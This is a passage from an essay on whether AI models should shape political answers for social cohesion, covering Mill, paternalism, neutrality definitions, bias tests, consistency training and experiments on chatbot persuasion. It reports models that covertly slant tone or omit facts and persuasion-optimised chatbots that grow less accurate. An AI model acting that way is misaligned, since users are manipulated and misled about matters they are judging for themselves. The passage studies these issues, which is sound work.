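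### Mill on free discussion

The classic argument for letting people hear unwelcome opinions is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill pointed out that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true opinion as a prejudice, and may eventually forget what it means.

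His argument applies fairly directly to a model that plays down differences between immigrants' countries of origin. If the differences matter for policy, voters lose true information they need. If the differences matter less than critics of immigration believe, its defenders never learn to explain why, and will argue badly when they first face someone who knows the figures.

Mill also discussed demands for temperate language, which resemble the proposal to adjust a model's tone. He considered insults a smaller offense than suppressing facts or misrepresenting an opponent, though he observed that people often do these things in good faith. He said people usually complain about rudeness in those who attack the prevailing opinion, because its defenders can be rude with few consequences. A developer who softens a model's tone should therefore check that the model treats scorn for immigrants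 the same way as scorn for people who want fewer immigrants.

Mill's argument only partly applies here, because he was writing about governments that punish speakers and neighbors who shun them. A model that omits a figure does neither, and the user can look the figure up elsewhere. Still, much of Mill's concern was for the listener, who misses the same argument whether a censor or a chatbot keeps it from her. How much she loses depends on what else she reads, so the objection becomes more serious as people rely more on one model, and to that extent the scale argument for a cohesion weight also supports the case against it.

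Mill defended free discussion by its long-run benefits to people and expressly declined to rest his case on an abstract right. Supporters can also appeal to such benefits in reply. If some ways of answering make people so angry that they stop listening to each other, a model that avoids them may help discussion. Supporters would need evidence that chatbots affect people this way.

### Whose good is at stake?

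People often call it paternalistic to shape an answer for social reasons. In a widely used definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person has not consented to it
- the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise serve that person's interests or values

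Suppose a developer trains a model to leave out crime figures by country of origin. This is paternalism if the aim is to spare readers anxiety and bitterness, but not if it is to protect immigrants from readers' hostility. The user loses the same information either way. Weighing social cohesion is meant to protect people outside the conversation, so the charge of paternalism fails in the cases that matter most.

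Training a model to weigh social cohesion may be harder to defend than paternalism, because a paternalist is at least trying to help the person whose information he controls. Such a model would control the user's information for other people's benefit, while the user believed it was advising her in her own interest. Patients are less likely to forgive a doctor who withheld bad news to protect the hospital than one who withheld it to spare them distress.

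Supporters of such training need to show that it prevents harm to others, which Mill accepted as a justification. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that society may punish someone who says the same to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob is likely to do serious harm within minutes. A person reading an AI's answer about crime at home is much more like the newspaper's reader than a member of the mob.

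Professional duties to outsiders are similarly limited. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This is an exception for grave danger, and the patient otherwise comes first. The ruling did not require therapists to weigh the interests of everyone the patient might meet.

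Supporters can object that this standard would excuse most pollution. No single car's exhaust harms an identifiable person, yet governments regulate exhaust because the total is harmful. Opponents answer that people breathe in exhaust without anyone choosing it, whereas an answer about crime affects the neighbors only through what the user concludes and then does. T. M. Scanlon relied on this difference in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) to argue that a government may not restrict speech merely because it persuades people that some harmful act is worth doing. He reasoned that autonomous people must be able to judge for themselves what to believe and do.

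Scanlon later decided that his principle was too strict, and it was a limit on governments, not companies. But it still shows why comparing a chatbot to a steel mill is wrong. The comparison treats the user as a mere channel for harm, when she can judge for herself what she reads. The principle also suggests where the objection from autonomy is weak. The user can reason with the figures by country of origin but not with a sneer at immigrants or their critics, so a developer who removes the sneer takes away nothing she needs to make up her own mind.

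### When the user's good and other people's coincide

Many real cases involve both the user's interests and other people's. The October 2026 Model Spec gives the example of a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. As Mowshowitz quotes the passage, the model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user think, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The advice protects the email's recipient, but it is justified by the user's own deeper commitments.

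A developer could stretch this justification to cover withholding divisive facts. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. A developer could easily go on to claim that everyone deep down wants to get on with their neighbors, so leaving out divisive facts only gives people what they want. The newer warning about deciding what someone "really" wants seems to apply here. The user can disagree if the model says, "You may want to mention how small these groups are, since your classmates include some of them", but she has no chance to disagree if it silently drops the figures.

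Doing whatever the user asks isn't a safe alternative. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which concerns people in distress, argues that overriding a person's stated wishes undermines autonomy and trust, but that complying uncritically abandons a duty of care. It also says that current training methods reduce this to a choice between safety and autonomy and leave the options in between largely undefined.

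Models can weaken people's judgment without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI's influence might fundamentally compromise a user's own judgment. It found severe potential for this in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations. At those rates, 100 million conversations would include between 10,000 and 100,000 with that potential. In one risk Anthropic describes, a model tells someone to put self-protection ahead of communication in a relationship, which displaces values the person actually holds. These risks concern personal matters, and the findings don't measure any effect on politics. But they do show that protecting users' autonomy takes more than a developer's promise to leave them alone.

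### Withholding information to make beliefs more accurate

A developer might also withhold information so that users believe fewer falsehoods. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this *epistemic paternalism* in a 1991 article and defended some forms of it. His main example was the courtroom, where judges keep certain evidence from jurors, such as hearsay and often a defendant's earlier crimes. They do this partly because jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight and may reach more accurate verdicts without it.

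Goldman's argument could apply to crime figures. Suppose the incarceration rate for immigrants from a small country is based on a few dozen people, and most readers take it as a fact about the national character. Leaving it out might give them a more accurate picture, although explaining the problem would usually be better. A cohesion weight, however, would count against a figure that readers understood correctly if it made them more hostile. Goldman's argument doesn't support that, because its standard is accuracy.

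By Dworkin's definition, the courtroom rules are hardly paternalism, since judges apply them mainly for the sake of the defendant and a just verdict rather than the jurors' own welfare. They therefore look like a precedent for controlling what one person hears for the benefit of another. But the rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides argue over how to apply them, and a higher court can review the judge's decision, whereas no one argues for including what a chatbot leaves out of its answer.

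Goldman also thought that the results of such control depend on who exercises it, how they select information, who the audience is, and whether the audience has other sources. Judges order jurors not to do their own research, but a chatbot user can check other sources. Withholding a figure therefore does her less harm, but it also does less to prevent a false belief. If she finds the figure on a hostile website, she may conclude that the chatbot was hiding it.

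### The argument from defaults

Supporters can repeat their point that every answer steers people somehow. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a school cafeteria manager who learns that the order of the dishes affects what children eat. She can arrange the food to improve their health, to raise profits or at random, but she has to arrange it in some way. Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the arrangement that is best for the children, as long as they remain free to choose other food. They call this approach libertarian paternalism. Their reasoning extends beyond the chooser's own good, since they also discuss defaults that mainly benefit strangers, such as rules on organ donation.

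A model is in the manager's position when it has to choose which fact about immigrants and crime comes first. Supporters argue that if influence is unavoidable, the model may as well choose the opening that leaves people on better terms.

Opponents can accept that a model's answers inevitably influence people and still care what guides that influence. A model can order facts by how directly they answer the question and how good the evidence is. This ordering also has social effects, and people can dispute it, but the user can compare it with her question, while she has no way to check a forecast about relations between groups. She also has a reason to trust an adviser whose choices follow from her question, and she would lose that reason if some of those choices were meant to improve relations in her community instead.

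Another answer is that steering is acceptable when it is open and people can refuse it. OpenAI has built much of its system on this idea. Users can change a model's tone or style with a hint, as when someone asks for a realistic pirate and gets swearing. Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI says keeps any shift in viewpoint visible. According to Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 edition, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that they would like to hear it.

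Publishing a cohesion default and letting users refuse it would protect their autonomy reasonably well if the default affected only tone. A user can notice that an answer is too gentle and ask for a blunter one, just as a child in the cafeteria can see the cake behind the fruit. But the user can't ask for a statistic that she doesn't know the model left out, so a default that omitted facts would not respect her autonomy, even if a careful reader could find it described in a model specification.

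Few people change defaults. Thaler and Sunstein emphasize pension plans, which many more employees join when the employer enrolls them automatically, although anyone may leave. Supporters of training AI systems to weigh social cohesion might welcome this, since a gentle default would reach nearly everyone. Opponents will object that the right to opt out then protects mostly the few who use it. Those few may also include the angriest users, for whom the developer had the most reason to soften answers.

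The person who overrides a default isn't always the user, either. In one example in the 2025 edition, a company that has built a product on the model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against it. OpenAI permits this and acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone changed the default. It is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't want outside customization to introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions. A company could likewise make its own product weigh social cohesion without telling its customers.

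Users can also use an override to favor cohesion. A man who has to discuss the crime figures with his brother at dinner can ask a model to help him do it without starting a fight. The model should then consider how his brother will react to each sentence, and may well suggest saving some of them for another day. Defenders of user autonomy need not object, because the man knows what he asked for and still has all the figures.

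## The middle view: fair treatment without a social goal

Some people agree that a model shouldn't try to improve relations between groups, but think accurate and useful answers are not enough. A model could get every fact about immigration right and still write warmly about one side's proposals and grudgingly about the other's. People who take this middle position want developers to train for even-handedness and accept whatever agreement or anger follows. They would consider a fair answer to the question about immigrants and crime a success even if it made half its readers furious.

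OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want this kind of fairness, and it matters commercially now that the White House requires "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. But researchers and companies define it in conflicting ways.

### Stray's definition of neutrality

Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a neutral model can change people's political views. A model that never did so would have to lie or withhold evidence, and Stray calls such a system dysfunctional. Someone who wrongly believed that immigrants fill American prisons, for example, would still believe it after the conversation. A developer who penalized every shift in people's voting intentions would penalize shifts caused by good evidence as much as those caused by tricks.

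Requiring only true statements isn't enough either, because a model can mislead by selection. Stray instead borrows from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that all sides of a dispute accept as a fair account of their views. He calls his version *maximum equal approval*. To apply it, a developer would:

1. identify the main sides of the dispute
2. generate many possible answers
3. ask people on each side whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others
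4. choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides share equally

Nobody could run a survey for every question, so Stray suggests training a model to predict people's judgments and using it much like a reward model.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put the definition into mathematical form. Let *s₁(y)* and *s₂(y)* be the two sides' approval of an answer *y*. The developer first discards any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other no less. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*, and the neutral answer is

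*y\** = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s₁(y)* − *s₂(y)*|

Suppose one answer wins approval from 80 percent of one side and 30 percent of the other, a second from 60 percent of each side, and a third from 50 percent of each. The second is better than the third because more people on both sides approve of it, and better than the first because it has equal approval from both sides.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including mass deportation and birthright citizenship. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five leading models each gave their ordinary answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two that each argued for one side and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph from each side.

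On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of the balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. For GPT-5.4's ordinary answers, the averages were 0.60 on the conservative side and 0.72 on the liberal side. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued for their own side, so balance reduced approval only slightly. On abortion, however, conservative approval fell 26 percent when the answer included the other side. A few people objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

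The study shows that people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer. It is weaker evidence on the crime question, because all 20 issues depended on values, such as whether to support mass deportation, and none on a figure like an incarceration rate. The main results are also based on whether people approved of an answer, a looser standard than whether it represented them fairly.

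Maximum equal approval is partly motivated by a social goal. Stray and colleagues hope that AI can "bridge" a polarized society, and they value neutrality because it keeps both sides' trust. But they measure whether people approve of an answer, and someone can approve of an answer while despising his neighbors as much as before. The definition therefore gives no weight to cohesion, though it does train a model to win its readers' approval.

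### Testing with mirrored requests

Another kind of test measures only how the model treats each side, not how readers react. A tester sends the model two requests that differ only in the political side they favor. A grader, usually another AI model, then compares the answers.

Anthropic uses such tests before releasing a model. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", so that people reach their own conclusions. It rewards such answers in training and adds standing instructions on neutrality to conversations in the Claude app. In the tests, a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96 percent. Anthropic has published the test and is working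 with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech, on a broader review.

Measured even-handedness depends on the topic and the grader. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models argue both sides of 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI grader then rated 14.5 percent of the 12,318 pairs uneven. Scores were lowest on immigration, gender and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were rated even-handed, and every model did worse on these three topics than on the rest. Other graders were more lenient, and one rated 97 percent of all pairs even-handed. A company's score of 95 percent therefore means little without knowing how strict its grader was.

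The same method works outside American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped the countries in legally equivalent scenarios. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the other models. *Polistemics* (2026) compared how models handled several German and Dutch parties. With good information, the models treated the parties mostly evenly, but the gaps grew when the information was missing or contradictory.

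Mirrored requests also avoid a problem with political quizzes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a model can't give a balanced answer to a quiz that accepts only "agree" or "disagree".

### What consistency training counts as manipulation

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, went further and used mirrored treatment as a training goal. They work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They are concerned with *covert political bias*, in which a model states no opinion but handles similar topics differently depending on their politics. Each answer may be defensible alone, so the bias shows only when someone compares answers. Their list has 38 techniques in seven categories:

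- **selecting information**, such as citing only one side's successes
- **framing and emphasis**, such as burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph
- **loaded language**, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it
- **agency and cause**, such as blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances
- **sources**, such as calling one expert "respected" and another "partisan"
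- **deflection**, such as answering a criticism by pointing to the other side's faults
- **double standards of proof**, such as demanding caveats for one side's claims only

One of their mirrored pairs is immigration reform and border security. Suppose a tester asks a model to argue that each is good. (The answers here are invented.) On immigration reform, the model writes: "Reform would let hardworking families live without fear. A 1986 law gave legal status to about 2.7 million people." On border security, it writes: "Supporters claim that border security keeps communities safe, but critics say it endangers migrants. This is a sensitive issue, and most immigrants obey the law."

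A grader would penalize several differences between the answers. The first states benefits as fact, while the second says unnamed supporters "claim" them, then undercuts them with "but". Only the first includes a date and a figure. "Hardworking" describes one side warmly, and "sensitive issue" suggests that the other request was improper. The last clause is true, but the model's argument for reform included no similar reminder.

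The model could fix the imbalance by adding doubts to the first answer or by making a proper case in the second. Phan and colleagues want it to make the proper case, because two evasive answers don't help much when a user has asked for an argument.

### Data, training and results

Their test contains 50 pairs of subjects, such as Islam and Christianity, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They put each pair into five request templates with four words (good, bad, right and wrong), which gives 1,000 mirrored pairs of requests. One AI grader compares the two answers for uneven rhetoric to produce a Sentiment Consistency score. Another grades how fully each answer does what the user asked to produce a Helpfulness Consistency score. The second name is misleading because the score is an average over single answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same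 as one that half-helped both.

For training, the researchers started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 with a clear left-right division. They wrote 500 one-sided requests, along the lines of "Tell me how bad open border policies are for American workers", and rewarded the model for answering them substantively. They also wrote 500 open requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both pretending to be neutral. A grader then placed the trained model's answer between the two, and the model earned

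reward = balance × substance

An answer earned 4 points for balance if it was at the midpoint, 2 if it had a moderate slant and 1 if its slant was as strong as an activist's. It earned 3 points for substance if it reached a real conclusion, 1 if it was noncommittal and 0 if it only listed facts. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced answer earned 12 with a conclusion and 4 if it was noncommittal. A moderately slanted answer with a conclusion earned 6, so the training rewarded it more than a balanced but noncommittal one.

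Phan and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and compared it with leading models of the time. GPT-5.5 graded the answers.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
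| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model also had the best combined score under three other graders, though one of them gave it only 45.2 percent for Sentiment Consistency. Instructions alone did not achieve this. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised its Sentiment Consistency to 50.8 percent but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4 percent.

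On Anthropic's public test, the training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82 to 98 percent and cut its refusal rate from 4 percent to zero. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 percent on that test but 39.3 percent on Sentiment Consistency. A model can evidently help both sides about equally and still write about them in different tones.

The training had side effects. The model's own policy preferences moved towards the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where a simulated Joe Biden scores −9.4 and a simulated Donald Trump +9.7. The researchers had not aimed for this, and they caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people agree on. The model also valued lives more equally. In forced choices between outcomes for different racial groups, the original model valued white lives above others by a typical factor of about 38. After training, the factor fell to about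 3.

Phan and colleagues report no general test of knowledge or reasoning, so the training may have weakened abilities they did not measure. Their test covers American and Western topics in single exchanges. What counts as balanced also depends on the activist answers, so if one activist is more extreme than the other, the model learns a false midpoint.

### OpenAI's test

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company looks for five faults in single answers:

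- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when there are several legitimate perspectives and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. The questions about the US border range from one that complains about "racist border militarization" to one that begins "Our country is being invaded". The model may match the user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay the same across all five slants. By this standard, a person who asks whether immigrants commit more crime and a person who asks whether they commit less should get the same figures, including the differences by country of origin.

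GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models showed slight bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so if only 1 percent of answers concerned politics, up to 1 percent of those could show signs of bias. Stray and colleagues criticize company tests for opaque methods, for reducing politics to American liberals and conservatives, and for not asking people to rate the answers. The criticism of opaque methods applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which released its data.

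The tests also use different standards for a fair answer, so a developer who promises even-handedness still has to say which standard it means. Stray and colleagues got the best results from a paragraph for each side and a closing remark that reasonable people disagree. Under Phan and colleagues' training, much the same answer would count as fence-sitting. An answer that ended with a verdict on border policy could get full marks for substance from Phan and colleagues but lose marks from OpenAI for stating an opinion.

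### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no position is politically neutral, because a moderate view is still a political view, staying silent favors whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Models also learn from text and ratings produced by people with opinions.

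But neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz observed, and Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate it. Each has a cost:

| Technique | Applied to the crime question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model explains what incarceration rates are but compares no groups | The user may feel confused or frustrated |
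| Reasonable pluralism | The model gives each reasonable reading of the figures | Long answers, and undue credit for weak views |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The slant can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives every user the same answer | Less room for personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's leaning | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
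| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers and possible misinformation |

Calling all of these neutral is a stretch. Reflective neutrality means giving users the answers they want to hear, which is close to sycophancy. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that a market of differently slanted models could deepen polarization. For someone who wants fair treatment from a single model, reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality are the most relevant.

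### When the evidence is one-sided

Equal treatment can mislead people when the evidence is unequal. Starting in 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics of such neutrality say it gives fringe views equal airtime, and *AI's Political Architecture* adds that many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy altogether. Modern national figures show that immigrants in the United States are less likely than the US-born to be incarcerated, so a model would likewise mislead people if it gave equal space to the claim that they are more likely to be.

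Models sometimes offer several viewpoints when a direct answer would be better. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a direct answer was appropriate. It offered several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time. The problem may be less common in science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models resort to false balance when a user doubts settled science, and found that this was not their main failure.

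The usual reply is to separate facts from values. A model can state the incarceration figures plainly and then present both sides of how many immigrants a country should admit. Stray and colleagues designed their definition for disputes about values, though they think most real controversies mix facts and values. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this.

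That hope seems too optimistic for the crime question. Suppose 80 percent of people who favor immigration and 40 percent of people who oppose it approve of an accurate answer, while 55 percent of each group approve of a vaguer one. Maximum equal approval selects the vaguer answer. A developer who used this definition would also need a rule that accuracy comes first.

Graders of answers to mirrored requests face a similar difficulty. Phan and colleagues count both false balance and applying more skepticism to one side as manipulation. To tell whether one side deserves the extra skepticism, a grader has to know which side has better evidence, and can't learn that by comparing the wording of two answers.

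### Which views count as sides?

A fair procedure must also specify which positions to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, even if they are implausible. A model needn't mention the flat-earth view to most users, but if a user believes the earth is flat, he would have the model give the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user will find the case for a round earth more convincing.

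Stray and colleagues suggest a more exact rule. If a model can represent *k* sides in a population of *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should get fair representation. With four sides, any group with at least a quarter of the population would qualify. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. If immigrants made up 10 percent of a country and shared a view that no one else held, the rule would guarantee them representation only if the model could represent at least ten sides. An answer about immigrants could easily leave out their view, unless the developer also considered how much the issue affects them.

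Minorities do better once they are on the list, because equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. Stray and colleagues offer this as a partial reply to the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They add that people often disagree about which side has more power.

Mirrored tests involve the same choice, but it is less visible because it is made when the pairs are selected. Immigration reform and border security aren't opposites, and many voters want both. Phan and colleagues also pair empathy with logic, and drag shows with beauty pageants. If two subjects differ in ways that matter, a model that describes them differently may be accurate, but a grader could still mark it down.

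### Fair answers that still divide people

A model can treat two sides alike and still leave them angrier at each other. Suppose two neighbors who disagree about immigration each ask for the fiercest case for their own view. If the model writes two equally fierce essays, it passes the mirrored test, but each neighbor reads only his own essay. Phan and colleagues' test includes requests that end "Don't hold back!", and it instructs graders to count emotional appeals, including appeals to fear, toward an answer's helpfulness.

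People who hold the middle view can reply that both men got what they asked for, and that a model that softened the essays would be deciding how angry citizens should be. They can also argue that a source both sides trust can help two neighbors settle a dispute about incarceration rates. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics, and more users trusted models instructed to be neutral.

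A developer is more like a sports league than a referee. A referee who applies the rules equally has done her job even if the fans fight afterwards, but the league can change the rules if fights keep breaking out. A pair of fierce essays, one for each side, is as fair as a pair of measured ones, so a developer can't choose between the pairs on fairness alone. Phan and colleagues had to make this choice in training, and they withheld the top helpfulness score from answers with extreme language. A developer could make the same choice for the sake of social cohesion without favoring either side.

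## Whether talking with AI changes political attitudes

Training AI systems to weigh social cohesion would achieve little if chatbots didn't change people's views. There would be almost no harm to prevent, and less reason to fear a company that shaped answers for social ends. Experiments since 2024 have found that a chatbot instructed to persuade can shift political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation. Ordinary chatbot use shifts them much less, often too little to detect.

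### Conversations designed to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. People could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

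Compared with the control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, and those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved them 6.1 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which would reduce a 9-point shift to between 3 and 4 points.

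Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied candidates instead of policies. They randomly assigned voters in the 2024 US national election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. People moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects were larger than those researchers typically find for video advertisements. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters*.

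An earlier experiment suggested that even stubborn beliefs could change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

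The journal Science has since attached a warning to this paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, but Science was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice.

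Other trials make the general finding fairly secure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, that reduction would move someone from the middle of the group past about 17 percent of the others.

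### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' instructions, training and size to see what made them persuasive. The table shows how much a conversation shifted people's views before each change, and how much the change added.

| Change | Points before | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to "be as persuasive as possible" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
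| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method made a small open model, which anyone could run cheaply, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

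Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common fear that AI would persuade by tailoring arguments to each user. Giving some models a user's age, gender, party, opinions and reasons for holding them made those models less than half a point more persuasive. Model size had a larger effect, but it was a poor guide to how persuasive commercial models were. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive.

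The number of checkable claims a model made best explained the differences in persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation between all the versions the researchers tried. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Some techniques that campaigners value were less persuasive than simply telling the model to persuade, including moral reframing, which links a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

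The researchers assigned instructions at random, but they could not add claims to a conversation without changing other things about it. A model that cites many figures may persuade partly because it sounds like an expert. A model can also produce figures faster than any person can, which may be one reason for the result reported in the 2026 paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

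Given these results, if a user asks whether immigrants commit more crime, the figures in the answer will probably affect his view of immigration policy more than how gently the model phrases them. A cohesion weight that changed only the tone would therefore affect opinion less than one that led the model to leave out figures, but opponents of a cohesion weight object most to such omissions.

### Persuasion and accuracy

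The models' claims were mostly accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 of them, and it rated 81 percent as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to rely on information, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. It was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Picking the most persuasive reply lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and that 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with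 16 percent in a typical conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all versions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. A model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes may include false ones because it has run out of good ones. The model that Costello and colleagues used changed minds, and a fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of its checked claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

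Models can also make more errors when arguing for one side. Nature Asia reported that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary, the political scientists Vargiu and Nai warned that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge.

The danger of a cohesion weight is in rewarding a model for its effect on readers. A reward model that learned which replies leave people friendlier to immigrants would work much like the one that learned which replies change minds. It could lower accuracy in the same way, even if no one asked for false statements. A developer would need to score accuracy separately and keep checking that it hadn't fallen.

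### Slanted models without orders to persuade

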